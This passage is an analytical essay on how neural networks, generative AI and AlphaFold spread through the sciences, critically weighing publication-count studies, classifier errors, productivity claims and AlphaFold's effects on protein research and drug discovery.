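Even if the doubling is real, it is better evidence of the supply of new tools than of demand for them, because a methods paper offers a tool that other researchers may not want. Krauss and colleagues find that methods papers make up 30 to 50% of papers at every level of citation, including the least-cited 1%, so many of these tools found few users. Demand is clearer for the few methods, such as the polymerase chain reaction for copying DNA, that thousands of biologists went on to use and cite.

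The differences between disciplines are easier to believe than the date of the jump, because a change in the database should have affected all disciplines at about the same time. Methods papers took off in the natural sciences and engineering in the late 1980s, but in medicine only in the late 1990s. Agricultural and environmental researchers were also late, which Krauss and colleagues attribute to the slow arrival of digital sensors, satellite imagery and mapping software. The same personal computers took about a decade longer to catch on in some fields, largely because those fields had less digital data to process.

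## How neural networks spread through the sciences

Neural networks, like personal computers before them, reached some sciences much earlier than others. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. Researchers train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections until its outputs match known examples. They usually do this with back-propagation, a method that became well known after a 1986 article in *Nature*. AlphaFold and the language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Scientists usually name their methods in their papers, so publication databases record this spread across decades and almost every field.

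### How researchers count AI papers

The simplest way to draw an adoption curve is to search titles and abstracts for a list of terms, then divide the number of matches by the total number of papers in each field and year. The curve depends heavily on which terms are listed. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, built their list from 197,439 abstracts in computing, mathematics and statistics, using software that finds phrases used in similar contexts to "neural network". The 30 phrases they kept, including "deep learning" and "hidden layer", matched 260,459 documents published between 1990 and 2018.

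A keyword search for "neural network" can also return papers about networks of brain cells. When Bianchini and colleagues removed neuroscience from a sample of health research as a check, the number of neural-network papers fell by almost half. Keyword searches also can't separate papers that train a network from editorials about AI in universities.

Trained classifiers are designed to avoid these mistakes by taking the surrounding text into account. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences to recognise similar work elsewhere. They compared its classifications of 1,320 papers with those of human experts. It scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged papers that use AI) and recall (the share of AI papers that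 it flags).

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, search for papers by keyword, remove false hits with a trained filter, and sort the remaining papers by what they do with AI. Some apply an existing model as a tool, which is close to plain reuse. Others adapt a model to a problem in their field, which is closer to rebuilding. A third group develops new AI methods. Ding and colleagues exclude papers that only discuss AI.

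The earliest part of an adoption curve is the least reliable, because even a good classifier can overstate AI use when AI papers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 papers out of 100,000 use AI, and that a classifier finds 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 950 real AI papers and 990 false ones, so the measured share is 1.9% when the true share is 1%. If 10,000 of the papers use AI, the same classifier gives a share of 10.4%, close to the true 10%.

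*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) covers the longest period, analysing 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications. A language model extracted the sentences describing methods from each abstract, then listed the methods and labelled each as AI or not. People checked 911 of the abstracts, all from 2012 or later, so the check doesn't cover the decades when AI papers were rarest.

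About 86% of the abstracts that the model flagged really used AI, and it found about 98% of those that did. In this sample, then, it wrongly flagged papers more often than it missed AI papers, although Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude the opposite. The sample can't show whether the published curve is too high or too low, because it deliberately included about as many AI papers as papers using other methods. The other papers are far more numerous in the full collection, so even a low error rate among them would produce many errors.

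Abstracts also omit some uses of AI. In 347,522 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*, the same model found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts. Both shares rose over time, so Castro-Torres and colleagues say that the trends agree, but the share rose faster in abstracts. Between the period up to 2019 and 2020–2024, it roughly quadrupled in abstracts, from 1.1% to 4.6%, and little more than doubled in full texts, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Authors may have started to mention methods in the abstract that they would once have described only in the methods section. The full-text results suggest that curves based on abstracts exaggerate recent growth, although nobody checked those results for false positives.

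Field labels add further errors. Web of Science assigns papers to fields by journal, so a neural network for reading X-rays may count as computer science or medicine depending on where it was published. Many papers also count in more than one field, so an AI paper that belongs to both chemistry and biology looks like adoption in each. The separate totals for the six disciplines that Hao and colleagues studied add up to 59 million papers, but only 41 million of these are different papers.

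### From computer science to the other fields

In the physical sciences and engineering, Castro-Torres and colleagues find a brief peak in AI use in the late 1960s and sustained growth from the late 1980s. By the 1990s, about 1% of the works that reported any method used AI. Growth sped up sharply around 2015, and the share reached 10.7% in 2024. This group includes computer science, where the share was 23.5%, so the overall share is a poor guide to how many physicists or chemists were using AI.

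AI use in the other sciences began to rise quickly around 2016. By 2024, 4.4% of works in the life sciences used AI, as did 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Use varied widely within these groups. About 10% of works in neuroscience used AI, but less than 1% of those in ecology and evolution did.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly survey of the field, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives shares for 2025. Earth science led with 8.8%, and the natural sciences as a whole stood at 6.8%. Here are the two groups that all three counts include:

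| Count | Year | Physical sciences | Life sciences | Papers counted as AI | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchini and colleagues | 2018 | 1.0% | 0.3% | Mention a neural-network term | All papers |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 2024 | 10.7% | 4.4% | Use an AI method, according to a language model | Works that report a method |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | 5.8% | 6.5% | Mention one of seven AI terms | All journal articles |

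The apparent near-halving of AI use in the physical sciences between 2024 and 2025 probably comes mostly from how the table's sources define the group. Stanford HAI leaves out computer science and engineering, the heaviest users, while Castro-Torres and colleagues include them. Different denominators add to the apparent fall, because leaving out works that report no method raises the AI share.

The life sciences show the opposite difference. Stanford HAI searched Web of Science for terms such as "machine learning" and "large language model", and counted any article that matched, whether it used AI or only mentioned it. Its figures are also from a year later, and the number of AI articles in the life sciences grew by more than a quarter in that year. The 2018 shares are low partly because Bianchini and colleagues searched only for neural networks, not other kinds of machine learning.

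Each series is better for tracking change over time than for comparing with the others. All of Stanford HAI's groups were below 1% in 2010. The physical sciences and engineering, with computer science included, had reached about 1% in the 1990s. The natural sciences were therefore at least ten years behind, though the two counts differ too much to calculate an exact lag.

The time it takes for neural networks to appear in half of a field's papers can't be measured yet, because even computer science hasn't reached that point. Many fields may never reach it. Some papers, such as those reporting a simple field experiment, have no use for a neural network, so adoption may level off well below 100%, as it did for hybrid corn in Alabama.

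The start date matters as much here as it did for computers. The take-off of 2015–2016 came about 30 years after the 1986 article, but only three or four years after a 2012 paper on recognising objects in photographs showed what large networks could do.

Bianchini and colleagues describe the growth between those dates as a double boom. The number of neural-network papers was growing by about 10% a year around 2005. Growth slowed around 2010, then rose to 20% a year by the end of their data. The most-cited works in the first boom were theoretical, including proofs of what networks could represent in principle, while those in the second were practical designs for handling images and text.

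Graphics chips made large networks affordable to train, and in 2015 Google released TensorFlow, free software that supplied many of the parts ready-made. Users still had to choose a network design and tune it. A laboratory with a programmer and plenty of digital data gained much more from the software than one with no programmer and little data.

### AI moves into other journals but stays apart

Bianchini and colleagues measured the share of each field's neural-network papers that also carried a computer science label. A falling share would suggest that the field's researchers were relying less on computer science to use the method. In the life sciences, the share fell from about 70% in 1990 to about 20% in 2018. In the physical sciences, it rose to 20% in 2000 and then fell to 10%.

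"Artificial intelligence in science: An emerging general method of invention" extends Griliches's phrase about hybrid corn to describe neural networks. The networks were general because many sciences had begun to use them, but still emerging because they appeared in only a tiny share of papers.

Duede, Dolan and colleagues found in *Oil & Water?* (2024) that papers engaging with AI had multiplied and spread well beyond specialist AI journals. But when they compared the papers' language, they found that AI work did not blend well with other work in the same field.

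The two findings are compatible. A soil science journal may publish a paper on a neural network that predicts soil moisture, which would count as acceptance by the field. If most of the abstract describes the network's design, the paper's language will still resemble computer science more than soil science.

Citations show a similar dependence on computer science. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that almost 75% of papers using AI cite at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30% of other papers. AI papers are no more likely than others to cite other fields outside their own. So the methods seem to spread from computer science, with little sign that, say, ecologists learn them from astronomers.

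Tracing particular methods from AI conferences into biology or medicine would be useful. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) maps citations among 36,113 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences. The map includes only citations from one ICLR paper to another, so it can't show how often biology or healthcare papers cite AI methods.

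Huang shows how quickly the supply of methods has grown, with submissions rising from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Reviewers' scores had almost no relation to how much a paper later changed the direction of research, at least on Huang's preferred measure. If specialists can't tell which new methods will matter, scientists in other fields have good reason to wait until a method has proved useful.

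### Who has the skills

Training is one of the complementary investments a field needs. In *Quantifying the Use and Potential Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2024), Jian Gao and Dashun Wang estimated how much different disciplines could benefit from AI and compared this with how much AI each discipline taught. The potential benefits were widespread, but teaching had not kept up. They also found that disciplines with more women or Black scientists were gaining less.

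Publication counts can make a field that lacks AI skills look uninterested, much as southern farmers looked uninterested before they had a suitable corn hybrid. Estimates of potential benefit can also mislead, because a field that looks well suited to AI may lack the data to train a model.

Many fields borrow deep-learning skills from computer scientists. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a paper on the economist Kevin Boudreau's website whose title page names no authors, reports that 37.4% of deep-learning papers have at least one author from a computer science department, as do 47.4% of papers on natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer. The physicists who moved into biology in the 1940s also brought their skills to another field, though most of these computer scientists presumably stayed in their own departments.

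### Gains for scientists and a narrower range of topics

Scientists who adopt AI appear to benefit from it. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Only 310,957, or 0.75%, used AI. Researchers who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI became project leaders after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who did not.

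Part of this difference could arise even if AI had no effect. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, regardless of its author, about 10% of scientists with ten papers would qualify, compared with 63% of those with a hundred, so the AI group would look far more productive.

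Hao and colleagues compared researchers with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. This accounts for some of the differences in talent and resources that existed before anyone adopted AI. It doesn't fully remove the problem of prolific authors, because two people with similar starts can later publish at very different rates. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. I treat the threefold figure as a description of who uses AI, and I expect the true effect to be smaller.

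The other main finding is that AI papers cover less ground. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, placing papers on similar subjects close together. For each field, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random and measured how far each group spread:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the average position of the group, so the measure is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the same pattern appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working separately on the same problem.

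Hao and colleagues found that AI papers clustered in areas that already had plenty of data. A topic's earlier citation impact and funding had almost no relation to how much AI it attracted. The link with data fits the slow arrival of computers in agricultural and environmental research.

The comparison shows that AI papers are more clustered than other papers, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". With AI in under 1% of papers, science as a whole could have stayed just as broad. Early users of any tool gather where it works best. Hybrid corn was concentrated in Iowa in 1936, but that didn't mean it would never reach Alabama. The worry about narrowing is stronger if scientists are leaving data-poor subjects for data-rich ones, but a comparison of papers can't show who has moved.

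Two other studies provide evidence of the clustering itself. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in most fields the five most popular topics make up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other papers. Bianchini and colleagues measured the novelty of papers in health journals by whether each paper cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper in their sample had cited together. When they considered only pairs of health journals, papers using neural networks scored 18.6% lower.

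Ding and colleagues analysed over a million papers from all fields and reached a more favourable view. They define a creative paper as one that is both novel and influential, and find that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth by this measure. Papers that used AI as a tool stood out for combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while papers that adapted a model to their field introduced more new terms.

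This probably conflicts less with the health study than it seems to. Medical papers that use neural networks often cite both medical and computer science journals, which is an unusual pairing. Bianchini and colleagues found lower novelty only after excluding such pairs. AI may be bringing a new method into a field without much changing the questions researchers ask.

None of these measures shows how long AI takes to raise a field's productivity, because papers and citations can increase without yielding more knowledge for the same money. Some AI papers are worse than useless. Castro-Torres and colleagues find that AI papers in dentistry are retracted at about twice the rate of other dentistry papers, 0.92 per 1,000 against 0.44, and that in education the rate for AI papers is higher by more than 12 per 1,000. Journals may be inspecting AI papers more closely, but a count that includes fraudulent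 and mistaken work still overstates how far the useful part of a technology has spread.

### Has generative AI spread differently?

*This Time Is Different* argues that generative AI has broken the historical pattern. It compares the spread of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), natural language processing, and generative AI through the sciences, using data to the end of 2024 from Dimensions, a commercial database of publications. For each of these three waves, the paper fits a curve in which the number of publications grows by a constant percentage every year.

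| Wave | Start years tried | Fitted growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1995–2005 | 12.5–18.1% | 4.2–5.9 years |
| Natural language processing | 1995–2005 | 19.4–20.8% | 3.7–3.9 years |
| Generative AI | 2010–2018 | 33.3–69.2% | 1.3–2.4 years |

The different start years make this comparison unfair. Suppose two technologies each grow by 60% a year for eight years and 10% a year after that, but one starts in 1990 and the other in 2016. A curve fitted to the older one from 2000 to 2024 gives 10% a year, while a curve fitted to the newer one from 2016 gives 60%. The newer technology appears to grow six times as fast only because the comparison leaves out the older one's first ten years.

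Deep learning has this disadvantage. The search term "neural networks" accounts for 95% of its papers, and researchers had been writing about neural networks for years before 1995. The term also brings in papers about brains, many of which would be old, and a steady supply of old papers makes growth look slower.

Peak growth rates are a somewhat fairer comparison. *This Time Is Different* puts them at about 90% a year for generative AI (in 2023) and about 50% for deep learning. Generative AI still grew faster, but less than twice as fast. It was still a small part of AI research in 2024, with a little over 40,000 of the 828,000 publications.

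The paper's bolder claim is that generative AI no longer needs the complementary investments that held back earlier technologies. A scientist can open a chatbot and type a question, with no programming and no help from a computer scientist. This is true of the chatbot, but most of the papers in the generative AI group aren't about chatbots. Of 113,450 papers, 16,674 concern ready-made tools such as ChatGPT, or about 15%. Another 84,367 concern the underlying algorithms, which still require expertise. (These and a small group that the paper classes as neither leave 9,278 papers unaccounted for, probably because only 116 of its 152 search terms have a category.)

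The two kinds of paper look quite different:

| | Ready-made tools | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a computer science author | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Average number of authors | 3.05 | 4.32 |
| Concentration in a few fields (0 = even, 1 = all in one) | 0.451 | 0.656 |

Algorithm papers, which make up three-quarters of the generative AI group, have a computer science author as often as deep-learning papers do, so their need for outside skills has not changed. Tool papers have one less often, which is evidence that some researchers can now manage without a computer scientist. The difference is also partly due to the tools' popularity in the social sciences, where fewer projects would have involved a computer scientist anyway.

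Small teams are weaker evidence. The tool papers have fewer authors than the algorithm papers in most fields, which the paper presents as a possible reversal of the long trend towards bigger teams. But Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in the natural sciences had 19% fewer authors than other papers, using data from 1980 onwards that mostly predate ChatGPT. So AI research already had smaller teams when scientists had to build the models themselves.

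It is also unclear how many of the papers that mention AI tools use them for research. After November 2022, many scholars wrote about ChatGPT's effects on teaching, law or publishing, and a search for "ChatGPT" finds those papers too. *This Time Is Different* treats the surge in the humanities as the best evidence that generative AI is open to everyone. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who try to count only papers that use AI as a method, estimate that these made up less than 1% of arts and humanities papers in 2024. They also find that in the social sciences and humanities, consistently more papers mention AI than use it, so much of the surge may be commentary.

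A ready-made tool moves some of the complementary investment from the user to the supplier. The chatbot's developer has paid for the data, computers and engineers, as electric utilities once paid for generators. The laboratory still has to learn when to trust the answers and reorganise its work around them, and *This Time Is Different* measures neither that effort nor its results. Abstracts are poor evidence of either, because a chemist who uses a chatbot to fix a program or shorten a grant application will rarely mention it there. Surveys and the tools' own usage logs are better evidence of this kind of use.

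## How AlphaFold spread beyond structural biology

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold for one problem and released it on a known date, so its spread is easier to follow than that of the thousands of AI methods that publication counts mix together. It reached much of protein science within about three years, but so far economists have found little sign of it in drug discovery.

### Fifty years of data and a blind contest

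A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, and databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and costs around $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence.

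AlphaFold relies heavily on comparing related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. For example, if most species have a large amino acid at position 12 and a small one at position 87, but some have the reverse, the two positions are probably neighbours in the folded protein, even though they are far apart on the chain. AlphaFold2, the version that made the system famous, uses a neural network to combine many such clues. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had released by April 2018, and on the model's own most confident predictions for other sequences (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

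Those structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1972. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their protein structures there to publish papers about them. Hill and Stein put the number of distinct structures at about 130,000, which would have cost $13 billion at $100,000 each. One contributor, the Protein Structure Initiative, ran from 2000 to 2017 and deliberately chose proteins from large families with no known structure. Fewer than 3% of its targets ended up in the archive.

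The archive was a complementary investment that structural biologists had made for their own reasons, long before DeepMind needed it. Accurate prediction came 48 years after the archive was founded and two years after DeepMind's first public attempt in 2018.

That attempt was an entry in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that computational biologists have held every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released, so nobody can train on the answers. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a team places close to their true positions. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) reports best scores of around 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered. In 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. The assessors consider a score of 90 about as accurate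 as an experiment, and CASP announced that AlphaFold2 had exceeded it on about two-thirds of the proteins.

The contest gave DeepMind, a newcomer to biology, a precise goal. Biologists had reason to believe the result because the contest's organisers had no stake in AlphaFold.

### What spread, and when

The table marks whether each step spread the system (including its predictions), its method or its team.

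| Date | Step | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | DeepMind releases the code and 365,000 predicted structures | System |
| July 2021 | A university group publishes a similar program, RoseTTAFold | Method |
| July 2022 | The database grows to more than 200 million structures | System |
| 2023 | Researchers report a molecule that blocks the protein CDK20, found with AlphaFold's help | System |
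| 2023 | ESMFold predicts more than 600 million structures | Method |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 adds DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules | Method and team |
| October 2024 | A fertility study uses a predicted structure to find out how sperm and egg join | System |
| By 2025 | Researchers train protein-design models on the database | System |
| June 2026 | John Jumper, who co-led AlphaFold2, moves to Anthropic | Team |
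| July 2026 | Researchers in Austria and elsewhere guide AlphaFold with laboratory data | Method |

Based on the CDK20 work, the transfer lag to drug discovery was about two years from the release of the code. That work was an early step towards a drug, though, so it would not count under a stricter definition of "working use" that required a medicine.

Protein designers start with a shape and look for a sequence that will fold into it, the reverse of what AlphaFold does. They can run AlphaFold on an invented sequence to check its likely shape, or train models on the AlphaFold Database. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) describes the database as a foundation for many such uses, and reports that AlphaFold 3 was trained partly on AlphaFold2's predictions.

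ESMFold predicts protein structures using a language model trained on protein sequences, instead of comparing related proteins. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it has made 600 million predictions for metagenomic proteins, which biologists know from DNA in environmental samples. An ecologist studying soil bacteria could therefore look up predicted structures for proteins from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory.

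All of these uses concern proteins and the molecules that bind to them, and even there, parts of AlphaFold don't always transfer well. *When Does Structure Help?* (2026) used the numbers that AlphaFold2 computes while predicting a structure as inputs for three other prediction tasks. These inputs gave a clear advantage only where a task depended on how distant parts of the protein chain fit together. Where evolutionary information was enough, a protein language model did better.

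Some of AlphaFold 3's developers worked at Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, so expertise moved towards medicine. But leading AI researchers now also have well-paid alternatives outside science, and Silicon Canals reports that Google's parent company had redirected Jumper from science to commercial coding products before he left.

### Why biologists could use it so quickly

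Free release mattered to AlphaFold's spread, and biologists objected when access was restricted. They waited eight months after the 2020 contest for AlphaFold 2's full code. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a Blopig post from an Oxford protein research group, welcomed the release because anyone could run the code on any protein. AlphaFold 3 was at first available only on a restricted server for non-commercial use. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed a letter protesting this, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024). After the first 500 had signed, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

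The AlphaFold Database let biologists look up a protein and download its structure without running any code, as with an entry in the Protein Data Bank. It was still gaining features in October 2026, including notes on individual amino acids that a language model had extracted from published papers.

Before tools were this simple, some users needed help. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold's release made structural biologists more likely to work with computer scientists, but that the effect shrank between 2022 and 2024. The paper attributes the decline to easier software, better tutorials and the AlphaFold 3 server. The server came too late to explain most of the decline, but the other two explanations fit the timing.

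AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the path of the chain is usually reliable, and above 90 the finer details usually are too, so a biologist can trust the core of a protein while ignoring a doubtful loop at its edge. But Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures in which roughly 10% of the "very confidently" placed amino acids were in the wrong position. Berkeley Lab, whose scientists took part in that comparison, calls the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experiments to confirm the details.

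Structural biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions in a step they already performed. Most X-ray crystallographers now recover the phases that their detectors don't record through molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess. Before 2021, this worked poorly for proteins unlike any that laboratories had solved. Since then, a predicted structure could serve as the first guess, which required no new equipment and little new software.

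Hill and Stein could measure how fast this use spread because crystallographers usually report their starting structure. They looked at proteins with no close relative in the archive, defined as one sharing at least 30% of the protein's sequence. By early 2024, over half of the new structures in this group solved by molecular replacement with a reported starting structure had started from AlphaFold. Adoption thus took less than three years among the crystallographers who needed it most. Where a close relative existed, the share was only about 10%. Crystallographers with a good template had little reason to switch.

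Virtual cells, which are computer models that predict how a living cell will respond to a change such as a drug or a disabled gene, have developed more slowly. Laboratories can test these predictions, since they routinely disable genes and observe the cells, but the field has lacked an agreed measure of success. A protein usually has one main shape to compare with a prediction, while a cell's response depends on the type of cell, the dose and the time since the change. Two teams can therefore report good results on different measures, with no way to tell which model is better.

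The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* reports that researchers at the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, have launched a contest modelled on CASP. Yusuf Roohani, one of the researchers, said that CASP "really formalized the protein structure prediction task". But a contest takes far less time to set up than an archive of data. DeepMind's success came 26 years after the first CASP and drew on structures that laboratories had been depositing for twice as long.

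### Experiments, papers and drug tests

Like Hill and Stein, and Mohnen and Gans, the economists Qian and Cavalli have studied AlphaFold's effects on laboratories. Qian's 2026 working paper, *AI in the Lab*, examines which proteins structural biologists choose to work on. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* examines how laboratories that competed in CASP reorganised after the first AlphaFold beat them in 2018.

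| Study | What it compares | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins with and without a laboratory structure before July 2021 | Research shifted towards those without one; no clear change in drug tests |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with more and less confident predictions | More follow-up experiments, but no rise in first structures |
| Qian | Very well predicted proteins and others of similar kinds | Structural biologists moved away from the well predicted ones |
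| Cavalli | Laboratories led by specialists and by generalists | Life-science specialists hired more computer scientists |

Hill and Stein compared about 44,000 proteins whose structures had already been solved in the laboratory with about 503,000 whose structures had not. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about the shapes of the solved proteins, but a great deal to what they knew about the unsolved ones. After the release, papers on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Hill and Stein excluded papers that mainly reported a structure, so the papers counted covered subjects such as protein function and disease.

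Papers on unsolved proteins increased only relative to papers on solved ones. In one of the regressions, the yearly number of papers per protein fell by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Most of the fall is probably because curators link papers to proteins by hand and take years to catch up. The result therefore shows a change in what biologists study, not an increase in their output. If curators process papers on little-known proteins first, the delay also exaggerates this change, particularly in 2024, when the records are least complete.

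Citations link part of the shift to AlphaFold. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it. If AlphaFold caused a 35% rise, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not have been written without it. Most of those papers must have relied on AlphaFold without citing it, either directly or through other work that used it, or else something besides AlphaFold contributed to the rise.

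Laboratories kept solving structures after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein found that the number of new deposits in the Protein Data Bank barely changed through early 2024, and that most deposits near the end of that period came from data collected after the release. The average confidence score of the proteins researchers chose hardly changed either. Qian found that structural biologists moved away from very well predicted proteins, but did so by making comparisons within narrow classes, where a shift can appear even if the overall average stays flat. According to Hill and Stein's summary, the shift was strongest for proteins that few other researchers needed.

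Mohnen and Gans measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They then tested whether experiments increased more after 2021 for proteins with a higher share, allowing for differences such as size and earlier research. Going from no usable prediction to a complete one raised total deposits by 41% and follow-up deposits on proteins that laboratories had already solved by 64%. Few proteins have a share near zero, so comparing the best-predicted quarter of proteins with the worst is more realistic, and this gives increases of 14% and 21%.

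These increases are compatible with Hill and Stein's flat totals. Mohnen and Gans's method removes any change that affects all proteins in a given year, so it can show experiments shifting towards well-predicted proteins even if the total stays the same. They write in their abstract that AlphaFold2 "increased experimental activity", but this comparison can't establish an overall increase.

Mohnen and Gans also found that deposits showing a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, while structures with entirely new folds fell by 62%. First structures of previously unsolved proteins fell too, though part of that decline had begun before AlphaFold. They worry that later AI systems will have richer data on familiar proteins and less on unfamiliar ones. New shapes of known proteins are still valuable, because AlphaFold tends to give only one shape for proteins that have several. AIhub's *Towards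 experiment guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes researchers using experimental data to try to fix this weakness.

Whether AlphaFold has broadened or narrowed biology depends partly on which activity is counted. Biologists can use a predicted structure to study what an unsolved protein does, so papers on unsolved proteins can increase while laboratories solve fewer of them. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) are more hopeful even about structural biology. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, they find that a decline in work on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. Their evidence covers the whole field, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins within it, so both could be right.

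The effects are harder to find in drug development. One early laboratory step is testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein counted such tests in a public database that draws on papers and patent applications, and found no significant shift towards unsolved proteins. Their central estimate is a rise of 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one on papers. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private.

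### Heavy use and faster discovery

AlphaFold is clearly popular. Its database had 1.34 million visitors in its first few years, and the main AlphaFold2 paper has more than 47,000 citations. But neither number measures how quickly biologists make discoveries. Many of the citations come from researchers building similar programs, and a visitor may look at a structure and learn nothing useful.

AlphaFold clearly helped one laboratory studying fertilisation in zebrafish. The laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, suggested that three sperm proteins join together to make this recognition possible, and experiments supported the idea. In Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, Hill says that such scientists would once have had to "just wait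 and hope that someone else would make a breakthrough". Deposit counts don't measure this kind of benefit, because the laboratory skipped an experiment it would otherwise have needed.

Estimating AlphaFold's average effect takes more than a few successful cases. *Impacts of AI in Science* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025) is a commissioned study that covers 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It reports that AlphaFold2's effects typically match or exceed those of other leading advances in the field, and that its use is strongly associated with novel structures. But according to Hill and Stein's summary of Yu (2026) in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold. Comparing users with non-users therefore gives a biased estimate of its effect, because some of the difference between them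 would have existed anyway.

The Innovation Growth Lab data also suggest that the effect weakens as research gets closer to patients. seongokryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* reports that papers linked to AlphaFold2 received twice as many citations from clinical articles, but that there was no significant effect yet on the clinical relevance of a researcher's or laboratory's work as a whole.

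The blog explains this with a formula from Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, that treats scientific productivity as the product of four stages: finding questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. AlphaFold mainly helps with design, and seongokryu argues that slow testing keeps the total gain small. The formula doesn't imply this, because doubling one factor in a product doubles the total, however small the others are. A bottleneck would be a stricter limit. A laboratory that can test only ten molecules a year can't test more if it has a hundred candidates instead of ten, though it may choose a better ten. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which is consistent with a bottleneck.

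For drugs, the bottleneck comes even before the first binding test. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. But drug developers first need evidence that a protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Before 2021, biologists had written far less about proteins with unsolved structures than about those with solved ones. Papers linking the unsolved proteins to disease have increased since about 2023, so the missing evidence may be coming.

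It is still early to expect approved drugs that began with an AlphaFold structure. Laboratories published the structure of a key HIV enzyme in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug to block it in 1995, after an unusually fast review. At that pace, a drug that began with one of the structures DeepMind released in July 2021 would reach patients in 2027. At the usual pace of 10 to 15 years, it would reach them between 2031 and 2036.

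## How far AI's strength in mathematics has reached other sciences

The AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are, unlike AlphaFold, general-purpose language models that also write code and answer questions. They produced results in theoretical computer science and physics within months. Results in biology and materials science will probably take longer, because researchers in those fields usually need an experiment to check an answer.

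### Mathematics from May to November 2026

The mathematician Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier language models could not reliably add two numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026 they began to settle questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

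| Date in 2026 | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May | The unit distance conjecture (1946) is false | An internal OpenAI model |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Anthropic's model Fable |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | An early version of OpenAI's model Astra |
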